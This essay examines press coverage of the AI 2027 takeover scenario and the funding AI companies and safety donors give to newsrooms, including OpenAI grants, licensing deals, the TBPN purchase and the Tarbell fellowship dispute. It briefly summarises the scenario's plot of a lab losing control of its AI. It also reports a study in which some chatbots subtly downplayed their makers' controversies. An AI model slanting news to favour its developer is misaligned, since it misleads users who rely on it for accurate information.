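The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on 15 May. The transcript, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), carries the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". In his newsletter the next day, *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?* (Douthat, 2025), Douthat gave three reasons to take the forecast seriously.

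Vice President JD Vance told Douthat in an interview the same month that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". When Douthat raised the idea of a pause, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Gyges quotes this answer in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* and concludes that if AI 2027's authors wanted officials to take a pause seriously, they failed completely.

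In Entman's terms, Vance accepted the problem but doubted the remedy. AI 2027 had made that easy for him by describing its scenario as "not a recommendation", which left readers to supply their own remedy. A reader worried about China can also find support in the plot, in which Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model in February 2027 and American officials go on to treat losing the race as the worst outcome. The exchange shows that the scenario reached Vance, but not that it changed any policy.

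Reporters could cover *AI 2027* without understanding its spreadsheets. The title gave them a year to put in the headline, and the plot had spies, a worried president and two endings, including one where the machines kill everyone. Kokotajlo was a former insider who had risked a fortune to speak freely, and Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* wrote that a number of his earlier predictions had "proved prescient". The financial risk is good evidence that Kokotajlo is sincere, and his correct forecasts are some evidence of skill, but neither helps a reader much in judging whether research will speed up fiftyfold.

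### Marcus's objections

*AI 2027* thanks Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of the AI industry, and others for reviewing drafts. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (Marcus, 2025), Marcus said he had read only a little of the draft. He praised the aim of getting people to prepare but wished readers were taking the scenario less seriously, calling it "a work of fiction, not a work of science."

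Marcus thought the storytelling hid a missing mechanism. Each AI in the plot is much better than the last, and the text gives little reason why. For example, OpenBrain's models improve by training on data that other models generate. Marcus pointed out that this works for mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers, but that nobody knows how to check an invented account of a war between India and Pakistan. AI 2027 addresses this by assuming that the models become good enough to judge such work themselves, but it offers little evidence for that assumption.

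Marcus also tried to estimate the probability of the scenario's plot. He supposed that it depends on eight independent steps, each with a 5 percent chance, which makes the chance of all eight about 4 in 100 billion. He chose the 5 percent for illustration, and at 80 percent each the result would be 17 percent. The steps are also not independent, since an AI that codes superbly makes the next advance in AI more likely. AI 2027 doesn't claim that events will follow its exact plot, and superintelligence could arrive by other routes.

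His argument about how a plot affects readers was stronger. He cited an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky in which people read about Linda, a politically active former student, and rated it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Each added detail makes a story less probable but easier to believe. Lifland acknowledged the loss of probability in 2026, when he described a tradeoff between detail and plausibility.

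The forecasts behind the story had weaknesses too. One of the two models for predicting when a superhuman coder would arrive assumed that the length of task an AI can complete keeps doubling, with each doubling quicker than the last. This produces a mathematical singularity by a fixed date, however weak the AI was at the start. A critic named Peter Johnson said that under this assumption even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. The forecasters conceded that they had built this part in a "quick-and-dirty way", but defended the trend as a real possibility and said they had relied more on their other model. The concession supports Marcus's complaint that the site's interactive graphs made the forecast look more scientific than it was.

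### Marketing, and who got on the air

Marcus's most serious charge was that the scenario was "practically marketing materials for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic", which raise enormous sums by persuading investors that AGI is close. He thought it would speed up the race that AI 2027 warns about, by helping the companies raise money and alarming hawks in Washington and Beijing. His charge is close to Vinsel's idea of "criti-hype", criticism that amplifies the hype around a technology.

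The scenario is odd as advertising, since OpenBrain gives its government false assurances and loses control of its product. An investor could still be impressed by the product's power and ignore the danger. But Marcus names no investor or official whom the scenario moved, so he has shown only a shared interest. The companies were also making the case themselves. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's advice to the White House science office in March 2025, a month before the scenario came out, that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Outsiders who arrive at a company's date make it more credible than the company could alone, but officials who planned around 2027 could have got the year directly from Anthropic.

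In November 2025 Marcus also complained, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* (Marcus, 2025), that the White House took its cues from podcasts such as *All-In*, *Dwarkesh*, *Lex* and *Hard Fork*, and that these had refused to let him give a rebuttal. That is his account alone, and hosts turn guests down for many reasons. Other shows aired criticisms that listeners would not have heard in the interviews with Kokotajlo. Bender and Hanna (2025), in *AGI*, spent an hour of their podcast on the scenario, which they called science fiction based on "TESCREAL nonsense" and hostility to China. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained argued that high test scores would take longer to turn into useful work than the scenario's authors expected.

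AI 2027 did more than most forecasts to attract disagreement. It offered $100 for any error and $2,500 for a good rival scenario, and invited sceptics to bet. Diego Basch bet the forecasters $100 that no superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028. Bets and bounties help to settle who was right, but they don't bring a critic's views to the audience that heard the original claim.

### "Doom" is delayed

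In July 2025 the forecasters added a note to the website saying that corrections to their model had pushed its median forecast back by a year and a half. In November Kokotajlo posted that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and that his estimate was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

Marcus announced that the doomsday scenario had "officially been postponed". He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, had also noticed and was angry at having been, in Marcus's words, "sold a bill of goods". Marcus also said that the country had built its AI policy and much of its economy around a fantasy, and that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not come this decade. But Kokotajlo's median forecast of about 2030 put the odds of AGI this decade near even, and it had moved by only about two years since publication.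 Anyone in the White House who took 2027 as a promise was relying more on the scenario's title than on its text.

News outlets reported the delay after the project released a new forecasting model on 31 December. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists stories in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Washington Post*, and says they contained substantial errors. Several compared the old most likely year with a new median, or with a forecast that used Lifland's later estimates, and presented the difference as a change in Kokotajlo's own view. The project accepted some blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently.

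The worst mistakes were in *Inc*'s *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), which claimed that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and now expected superintelligence in 2034. In the scenario, April 2027 is when OpenBrain's safety team tests its new coder. Readers would have thought he had moved his date by seven years, when his median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which had almost the same headline as the *Guardian*'s story, was more careful and explained that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess. *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline*, in the trade publication Capacity, called 2027 the scenario's "central estimate", which repeats the confusion between the two kinds of date.

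### The dates move forward again

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo published grades for the scenario's predictions about 2025. In April they moved their forecasts to earlier dates, in a post subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier again.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Where people heard about it |
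|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | *New York Times*, podcasts, nearly a million website visits |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | A note on the scenario's website and posts online |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo's post, then Marcus and Krishnan |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | At least five national newspapers and magazines, then the trade press |
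| April 2026 | Earlier | Earlier | The project's blog |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | The project's blog |

The move to earlier dates seems to have attracted very little news coverage, but people who already followed the project were interested. The April post got 165 likes on AI Futures Project's blog, compared with 188 for the December model that set off the January headlines and 65 for the post correcting those headlines.

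The delays of July and August 2025 also passed quietly, so a preference for news of delay doesn't fully explain the coverage. The January stories had a new website to report on and a clear reversal, in which a forecaster known for warning of doom had postponed it. Editors are much less likely to want a story about a forecaster revising his revision. But someone who relied on newspapers would have heard in 2025 that AGI was due in 2027 and in January 2026 that the forecasters had backed down, and might never have learned that they had since moved part of the way back.

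Kokotajlo kept his access to Washington after the revisions, and testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. That July, his team had published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which presents the remedy that the first scenario left out. It depicts a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview about the plan. Unlike the first title, this one gives the year when the team thinks superintelligence should arrive, rather than when they expect it.

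## What AI companies pay news organisations

The AI Futures Project reached the press with a free website and a good story, but AI companies can also offer money. Since 2023 they have given news organisations grants and free software, and paid to use their articles. In April 2026 OpenAI bought a talk show. The usual safeguard is an editorial firewall, a rule that funders have no say in what journalists report.

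OpenAI is the largest corporate donor to American newsrooms. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, puts its cash gifts at $25 million, many times what Microsoft or Google has given, and says that Anthropic has not yet donated. Tofel used to run the business side of ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom. He occasionally consults for two of the organisations that distribute OpenAI's money, so he has no obvious reason to disparage the recipients.

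### Grants and vouchers

In 2023 OpenAI gave the American Journalism Project, which supports non-profit local newsrooms, $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits. Nieman Lab, a publication about the news business, explains that such credits amount to vouchers for running a company's AI models. Under the deal, the project made grants to 31 of its more than 50 newsrooms, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. In July 2026 OpenAI renewed the arrangement with $5 million in cash over two years and $3 million in credits.

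According to the American Journalism Project's *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support* (2026), newsrooms have used AI to translate articles, write to donors and summarise public meetings. Four of them used it in their year-end appeals and saw donations rise by 30 percent, though the announcement doesn't compare them with newsrooms that wrote theirs without AI.

In October 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a second programme with the Lenfest Institute, a non-profit that owns the *Philadelphia Inquirer*. OpenAI and Microsoft each promised $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in credits. The first recipients were the *Inquirer*, the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, the *Seattle Times*, *Newsday* and Chicago Public Media, which owns the *Chicago Sun-Times*. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* reported that each newsroom would get $500,000 to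 employ an AI specialist for two years, and that OpenAI and Microsoft would get no licence to use the newsrooms' articles.

OpenAI has also supported WAN-IFRA, a global association of news publishers, since 2024. Their programme has offered training, advice and credits to more than 165 newsrooms, but OpenAI doesn't say how much its support is worth.

Software credits are worth less to a newsroom than the same amount of cash, because the newsroom can spend them only with the company that issued them, at prices that company sets. If the software proves useful, the newsroom may become a paying customer when the credits run out. Of the $28 million promised to the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute, $13 million is in credits.

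Tom Rubin, who runs OpenAI's dealings with publishers, told Axios that the local partnerships serve the company's mission and show that "the technology can benefit society". Tofel thinks the company almost certainly sees the partnerships as marketing that may also soften demands for regulation and taxes. He cites no internal document, and the two explanations could both be true, since a company can believe in its product and also want newsrooms to buy it.

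### Paying for articles

Licensing deals involve much more money. An AI company may want articles to train a model, which learns patterns from them. It may also want the model to answer questions by looking up current articles and summarising them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Digiday's *Media Briefing* noted in 2025 that the deals were moving towards this second use. According to OpenAI (2025), the *Guardian*'s agreement that year lets ChatGPT show extended summaries of the newspaper's articles with credit and links. *Guardian* staff also get a business version of ChatGPT.

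The Associated Press signed OpenAI's first licensing deal with a news publisher in July 2023. OpenAI later had about 40 such deals with content businesses, mostly large English-language publishers, according to the journalism trade publication Press Gazette. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) counts about 280 deals between AI companies and rights holders of all kinds by April 2026.

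AI companies seldom disclose what they pay, so the figures come mainly from press reports. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering publishers between $1 million and $5 million a year. Its deal with News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, was reportedly worth far more, at least $250 million over five years. Press Gazette also lists deals between Amazon and the *New York Times* and between Meta and News Corp.

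| Payer and recipient | Date | Cash grant | Credits or software | Payment for content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to the American Journalism Project | 2023 | $5 million | $5 million | None announced |
| OpenAI to the American Journalism Project | July 2026 | $5 million | $3 million | None announced |
| OpenAI and Microsoft to the Lenfest Institute | October 2024 | $5 million | $5 million | None |
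| OpenAI to Axios | 2025 | Money for new local newsrooms, sum undisclosed | AI tools | Part of the same agreement |
| OpenAI to News Corp | 2024 | None announced | Not stated | Over $250 million in five years (reported) |
| Amazon to the *New York Times* | May 2025 | None announced | Not stated | $20 million to $25 million a year (reported) |
| Meta to News Corp | March 2026 | None announced | Not stated | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |

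If these reports are right, OpenAI pays News Corp about twice as much each year as it has given American newsrooms in all the gifts Tofel counts.

Axios's agreement with OpenAI could reasonably count as either a sale or a subsidy. OpenAI can use part of Axios's archive, and its money helps Axios open local newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville.

The journalism professor Jeff Jarvis called OpenAI's payments essentially hush money and "pure lobbying" to prevent more copyright lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI partners with Axios in latest media deal*. But buying a licence to avoid a lawsuit is ordinary commerce, and publishers that sell one can say they are charging for their work. Meredith Kopit Levien, chief executive of the *New York Times*, defended the Amazon deal on the principle that good journalism "is worth paying for". The suspicion of lobbying is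 more plausible when the payer gets little in return. Google's first AI deals with publishers, in December 2025, were not licences, and Press Gazette compared them to an earlier Google scheme that many people saw as a way to win goodwill.

### Publishers in court

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, after nine months of negotiation. It asked for damages and the destruction of all models trained on its articles. OpenAI replied that people don't use ChatGPT as a substitute for a subscription, and that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to make the chatbot reproduce articles word for word.

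Many others followed. Eight newspapers owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital sued both companies in April 2024, the non-profit Center for Investigative Reporting did so in June, and a group of Canadian publishers sued OpenAI in November. Nine more of Alden's newspapers sued in November 2025, seeking over $10 billion. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google over the AI summaries in its search results, and CNN sued the answer service Perplexity in May 2026.

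Some publishers sell to one AI company while suing another. News Corp licenses its articles to OpenAI and Meta but is suing Perplexity. The *New York Times* sells to Amazon. The *Guardian* has a deal with OpenAI and has joined a suit against the Canadian company Cohere. *Newsday*, one of the newspapers where OpenAI and Microsoft pay for an AI specialist, has joined the same suit.

OpenAI had some success in 2026. The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win* reported in July that a judge had refused the Indian news agency ANI a preliminary injunction. ANI's evidence was mostly articles published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned from them. In September the US Justice Department supported OpenAI against the *New York Times*, arguing that the public benefits of training on news articles "far outweigh any competitive harm". Boston 25 News' *Trump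 administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* quoted the newspaper's reply that the government was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies". *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling at the start of November.

A newspaper's lawsuit against an AI company creates a conflict of interest just as a payment from one does, though it may make coverage too harsh rather than too gentle. A reporter at the *New York Times* who writes about OpenAI, for example, works for a company that could win a great deal of money from its lawsuit against OpenAI.

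### OpenAI buys a talk show

On 2 April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, which broadcasts a three-hour live show about technology and business every weekday. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026) described the purchase as "aimed at driving the conversation around AI". OpenAI didn't disclose the price, but Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) cited reports that it was in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. That would be at least four times the total gifts to newsrooms that Tofel counted. TBPN was an 11-person company that had made about $5 million from advertising in 2025.

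OpenAI (2026) published the editorial terms in a message to staff from Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications. The agreement explicitly protects TBPN's right to choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. But TBPN reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and Simo also wants its hosts to help with OpenAI's communications and marketing outside the show. Hosts who question guests about OpenAI would then also advise the company on its marketing, so their editorial and commercial work would not be separate.

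OpenAI and the hosts responded to this concern. Sam Altman wrote that he didn't expect the show to "go any easier on us". John Coogan, one of the two hosts, said he and his co-host could say whatever they wanted because they were live. Lehane told Semafor that the show would be more effective if its independence was recognised. That gives OpenAI a reason to leave the hosts alone, but it also shows that OpenAI wants the show to achieve something. OpenAI's newsletter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s OpenAI just bought popular talk show TBPN*, pointed out that larger companies have long owned the big American television networks.

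TBPN's hosts were already close to OpenAI before it bought the show. According to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026), Coogan said on air that Altman had invested in his first company and that they had known each other for about 13 years. Friendly interviews with Altman after the sale would therefore be weak evidence that the sale had changed the show. Axios also doubted whether executives from competing companies would still appear, which would be easier to check by counting guests from Google, Meta and Anthropic before and after April 2026. The show is giving up its advertising business, which frees it from sponsors but makes it more dependent on OpenAI.

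### Does the money change the coverage?

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether grants or licences from AI companies change how newsrooms report on AI. The closest research is about the money that Google and Facebook gave to journalism in the 2010s and early 2020s. It applies only by analogy, because Google and Facebook sold advertising and sent readers to news sites, while AI companies want newsrooms' articles and hope to sell software to newsrooms.

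The crudest danger is that a funder asks an editor to change or drop a story. None of the reporting on the AI deals describes such a request. In interviews about Google's funding, managers and journalists at German publishers also said the company had not tried to influence editorial decisions. Tofel says he has often seen editors keep their independence from funders. Such a request would cause a scandal if it leaked, so a sensible company would probably not make one.

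Journalists may censor themselves without being asked to. An editor may drop an idea for a critical story because the newsroom's grant is up for renewal, perhaps without admitting the reason. Several of the German journalists feared this, and one compared it to the way dogs learn not to bite. *Google's Media Takeover*, by the Tech Transparency Project, a group that investigates technology companies, found growing unease among the recipients of Google's money that it surveyed. That unease is a reason to check whether their coverage has softened, but it doesn't show that it has.

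A study could test whether these deals affect coverage by comparing outlets over time. Suppose 50 percent of a newspaper's articles on OpenAI were critical before it signed a deal and 40 percent afterwards. If the figure also fell from 50 to 40 percent at newspapers without a deal over the same months, the deal probably wasn't the cause. If it stayed at 50 percent at those newspapers, the deal might be the cause. The deals began at different times from 2023 onwards, so a single scandal or product launch would not coincide with all of them. Stories that an editor never commissioned would be harder to find, but researchers could list events that most newsrooms covered and see which outlets ignored them.

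Judging whether OpenAI's money has affected Axios's coverage requires comparing its stories with earlier ones and with those of other outlets. Taken alone, its 2026 story on the American Journalism Project's grant looks like deference to a funder, because it quotes only an OpenAI executive and the head of the organisation that received the money. But Axios's 2024 story on the Lenfest programme, published before it had its own deal with OpenAI, also quotes only people involved in the programme, and so does Nieman Lab's. Reporters often write up grants this way, and British newspapers were already relying heavily on industry sources in 2018. Axios has also been tougher on OpenAI since the deal, writing that the purchase of TBPN was part of an effort to "shape the public conversation on AI".

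Axios disclosed its agreement with OpenAI at the end of the 2026 story and added, "Axios has editorial independence." The disclosure mentions the archive, the local newsrooms and the AI tools, but not the amount of money, so readers can't judge how much Axios would lose if OpenAI left. Tofel wants newsrooms to disclose the original funder of AI projects as well as the organisation that passed the money on. A reader who sees only the Lenfest Institute's name would not know that OpenAI and Microsoft had paid.

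### Depending on a funder

In *Funding Intermediaries*, Papaevangelou (2022) identified 6,773 organisations that took part in Google's or Facebook's journalism programmes between 2017 and early 2022. He also found 86 intermediaries, such as journalists' associations and universities, that handed out grants, judged applications or ran training. The American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute now act as intermediaries for OpenAI. They choose newsrooms on the company's behalf, which protects the firewall between funding and editorial decisions, but they also give OpenAI contacts and respectability.

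The large number of organisations exaggerates how dependent they were. At least 5,437, about 80 percent, had received pandemic relief from Google, usually between $5,000 and $30,000. A grant of that size can keep a small newspaper open for a few weeks but doesn't tie it to Google for years. A newsroom that builds its archive search, translation and fundraising on one company's models may find it much harder to leave. Papaevangelou borrows the term "infrastructural capture" for the state in which a news organisation can't keep going without the resources of a company it is supposed to scrutinise. He argued on Tech Policy Press' *Journalism, Platforms, and the Challenges of Public Policy* that the platforms presented their grants as remedies for a crisis while ensuring that the remedies used their own tools.

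Companies can also stop paying. Tofel recalls that Facebook was a significant funder of news until it lost interest, and he advises newsrooms not to count on OpenAI's money long term. The Lenfest fellowships last two years, after which each newspaper will have to find the salary elsewhere or lose the specialist who built its tools.

There is better evidence that companies use such money to deal with governments. In 2013, when the French government was considering a tax on Google to compensate publishers, Google set up a €60 million fund for them instead. The Tech Transparency Project found that Google's media funding generally followed threats of regulation. Even so, French publishers later complained to the competition authority that Google was negotiating with them in bad faith, and the authority fined it €500 million. Papaevangelou concludes that funding guarantees neither favourable coverage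 nor lighter regulation. He thinks the companies mainly wanted political and reputational gains, but he had no interviews to confirm it. Turvill (2023) reports in *Google and Meta have made 6,773 grants to news publishers* that the companies refused to give him their payment data.

### Access to executives and to readers

Technology reporters need executives to return their calls, and a company can reward a friendly outlet with interviews or early news. Axios got the exclusive on the renewal of the American Journalism Project's grant, with executives supplying the details. But companies gave exclusives to reporters they liked long before they paid for archives, and there is no evidence that outlets with paid deals get more of them.

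Publishers also want to reach ChatGPT's users, and the evidence that money matters is stronger here. Press Gazette reports that licensing deals bring a publisher extra prominence and traffic through large boxes in some of ChatGPT's answers. When journalists tried an early version of ChatGPT's search in November 2024, it linked mostly to OpenAI's partners, according to Poynter (2024). Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute warned that such trials are anecdotal, but said the pattern was unsurprising because the deals probably included displaying partners' articles. A small newspaper without a licensing deal could publish the best investigation of an AI company and still reach few of the people who ask that company's chatbot for news.

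Chatbots may also be biased towards the companies that make them. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Some companies' models played down their own makers' controversies, and the bias was too subtle to notice in ordinary use. The test involved no newsrooms, but a newspaper that uses free credits to summarise the day's technology news could pass on such a bias without any pressure from the company on its editor.

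### Training that takes AI for granted

OpenAI also funds journalism education and training. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced more than 400 free ChatGPT subscriptions for students and staff at the journalism schools of the City University of New York and Northwestern University. That year it also trained reporters at the conferences of four associations of minority journalists. In 2023, it gave New York University a grant to help launch an initiative on ethics and journalism.

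The people who run these programmes tend to treat the spread of AI as inevitable. Gina Chua, who directs the New York centre that will distribute the subscriptions, called AI a technology that journalism "will need to adapt to and shape". The American Journalism Project calls its AI work a "strategic imperative". Jim Friedlich, head of the Lenfest Institute, said its fellowships would help newsrooms "explore, implement and advocate for AI business solutions". Advocating for those solutions could conflict with a newspaper's job of reporting on whether they work.

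This resembles the inevitability João Magalhães found in newspapers' coverage of AI. But nobody has tested whether the training changes how journalists write. Chua and Friedlich may well have held these views before OpenAI paid for anything. Tofel, who distrusts the company's motives, also wants newsrooms to use AI more creatively.

Training could make reporters more sceptical. OpenAI says that students should learn the limits of its tools, and a reporter who has corrected a chatbot's invented quotations is well placed to question an executive who predicts superintelligence. The sponsor's assumptions may have more effect on what the course leaves out, such as the copyright suits or the case for not using AI at all. Groups worried about AI also fund journalism fellowships, so the same concern applies to them.

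## The dispute over journalists paid by the Tarbell Center

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a non-profit that trains reporters to cover AI and pays their salaries while they work at news organisations. Most of its money comes from donors who think advanced AI could do enormous harm. In autumn 2025 one of its reporters wrote a damaging story about OpenAI for NBC News, and OpenAI objected to the source of the reporter's salary.

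### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

The story concerned subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents or give evidence. In early August 2025, during a court fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI served two on Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees. One named the group and the other its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. On 10 October, Calvin accused OpenAI of intimidation. According to Fortune (2025), he alleged that the company had tried to undermine a California law on AI transparency while legislators were still debating it, and that the Musk case was a pretext. Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, played down the subpoenas as routine fact-finding.

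NBC News reported the same month that at least seven non-profits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas, according to Futurism. Tyler Johnston, who founded one of them, later said that OpenAI had asked about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor his group had spoken to. NBC's story also mentioned the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. Musk's foundation had been a major donor to the institute, so OpenAI had some reason to ask about his money. It is less clear what Johnston's conversations with Congress had to do with Musk.

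OpenAI then complained privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid the story's author and that the Future of Life Institute was one of Tarbell's donors. NBC quietly added a disclosure to the article. Tani (2025) made the complaint public that December in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, on the news site Semafor. Tani wrote that OpenAI was frustrated by who paid for the reporting, not by the reporting itself. OpenAI declined to comment. Crosson, who runs Tarbell, said it was "telling" that the company attacked the reporting without addressing its findings.

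OpenAI was right about the disclosure. Readers should have known from the first day that the institute was both a subject of the story and a donor to the body that paid the story's author. But the link gives little reason to doubt the story's main facts. Fortune and Krietzberg had both reported on Encode's subpoenas, and Kwon had defended the subpoenas rather than denying them.

### How a fellow gets into a newsroom

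Tarbell screens applicants before newsrooms choose among them. According to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, applicants for 2027–28 take a work test, interview with Tarbell, and then meet newsrooms. Fellows spend about nine weeks on a remote course and a week at a summit before working as full-time reporters for nine months. Most will earn between $75,000 and $120,000, and senior fellows up to $135,000. Placements can be extended for a second year, and Tarbell has paid for some extensions.

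People at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, told Tani that the host's own editors direct the fellows' work, but none of them would discuss the arrangement on the record. *Time* has had four fellows, and the *Guardian*, the *Los Angeles Times*, The Information and the *South China Morning Post* have also taken part. Tani disclosed that Semafor briefly had a fellow too, but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. An expert on the ethics of non-profit journalism declined to give him an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

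Crosson describes two firewalls, one between the donors and Tarbell and one between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Together they bar anyone who supplies the money from assigning a story or changing its angle. They don't cover the choice of fellows, the contents of the course, or the decision to pay for a second year. Tarbell can therefore pick an applicant who already wants to write about AI and pandemics, although it can't order a reporter at Bloomberg to do so.

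Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", so it matters what it means by understanding. Its 2025 appeal for donations on Manifund, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, said newsrooms would fail to cover AI urgently enough partly because journalists doubt that AI could transform society within 20 years or threaten it on a large scale. Tarbell attributed this doubt mainly to journalists not having studied the evidence. It wanted every major newsroom to have a team with a deep understanding of such risks. An organisation that regards scepticism as a gap in knowledge may favour believers when it tests applicants' knowledge, even if its assessors try to be fair.

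This supports the critics better than anything in the published attacks on Tarbell, but it isn't conclusive. Tarbell also told donors that newsrooms were short of money and specialists, which is true whatever one thinks of the risks. In a parallel appeal to the general public, also titled *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, it mentioned deepfakes and biased algorithms before extinction, and acknowledged that the AI companies' goals "may simply be marketing hype".

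Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which it aims at policymakers and AI company staff. The firewall between Tarbell and the newsrooms can't apply there, since Tarbell is the publisher. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as the publication's main funder and says funders have no part in its editorial choices.

### Who pays Tarbell

Manifund, the site that hosted the 2025 appeal, also keeps a database of grants. Its page *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists $26.0 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2026. Coefficient Giving, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave $23.1 million, or 89 percent. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $2.1 million, or 8 percent. That total is slightly more than the $25 million in cash that, by Tofel's count, OpenAI has given American newsrooms.

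OpenAI's complaint centred on the Future of Life Institute, which gave $150,000, about 0.6 percent of the total. Its share was larger when NBC published the story, because some of the other money came later. Tarbell reports the gift only as between $100,000 and $1 million.

Coefficient Giving matters far more to Tarbell than the institute does. Moskovitz signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Tani says the foundation has ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. The foundation's director of communications, Naina Bajekal, used to be executive editor of *Time*, which hosts Tarbell fellows. She told Tani that the foundation is not involved in decisions about coverage. If she is right, its influence comes from paying for more reporting on AI, whatever the content of individual articles.

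Like OpenAI's funding, the money behind the warnings about AI comes largely from the technology industry. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and Tallinn his in software, and the Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. The dispute over Tarbell is therefore partly a disagreement among rich technologists about how dangerous AI is.

### Fellows in the Senate

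Some of the same money has also funded people working in government. According to Tani, Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had "effectively created" the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon funded fellows who worked on AI in Democratic senators' offices.

In both fellowships, an outside body pays the salary and the host supervises the work. But readers can see what a news fellow writes, and the companies can respond in public, while a Senate fellow's advice on a bill may stay private. Horizon therefore raises the harder problem, which a disclosure at the foot of an article does not solve.

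Open Philanthropy disliked the coverage it got, especially a series of critical articles in Politico. In 2025 it hired more communications staff with political experience and changed its name.

### The charge that the press missed the network

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied writing about technology for two decades, argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that most journalists ignored these connections. She says they quoted warnings of catastrophe without mentioning the movements behind them, effective altruism and rationalism, or the movements' biggest funders. She names Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whom a jury later convicted of fraud. She wants journalists to ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it, and who pays for that person's work.

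She offers no count of articles, but coverage of the pause letter gives her claim some support. PC Gamer's article named the Musk Foundation as the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor, though the cryptocurrency gift was more than a hundred times as large as the foundation's donation. A reader could reasonably have concluded that Musk was the institute's main backer.

One weakness in her argument is that she applies her questions mainly to one side. She justifies this by saying that optimists build AI while "doomsayers" try to stop them, but she also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, boasting that the forum's ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he is right, the two groups can't be as separate as she says.

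The other weakness is that her interviews suggest a simpler reason for frightening headlines, which is that people read them. A *Guardian* writer said his article on AI's worst outcomes had five times as many readers as the one on the best. In a British analysis from early 2023, only 13 percent of headlines were about helpful uses of AI. Tarbell's fellowship had seven places the following year. Editors evidently didn't need a subsidy to publish alarming stories, though one could still make them longer, better researched or more frequent.

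Tarbell seems to know that its donors can embarrass it. In September 2026 it returned the $28,650 it had raised through Manifund, because the site had hired Caroline Ellison, who once ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm. That was about a tenth of one percent of the money Tarbell had received since 2022.

### What the fellows write

The conservative *Washington Examiner* looked for bias in the fellows' articles. Its review, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, found that AI safety and regulation were among the subjects the 2025 fellows covered most. The review gives no figures and doesn't compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, who may well have written about the same things.

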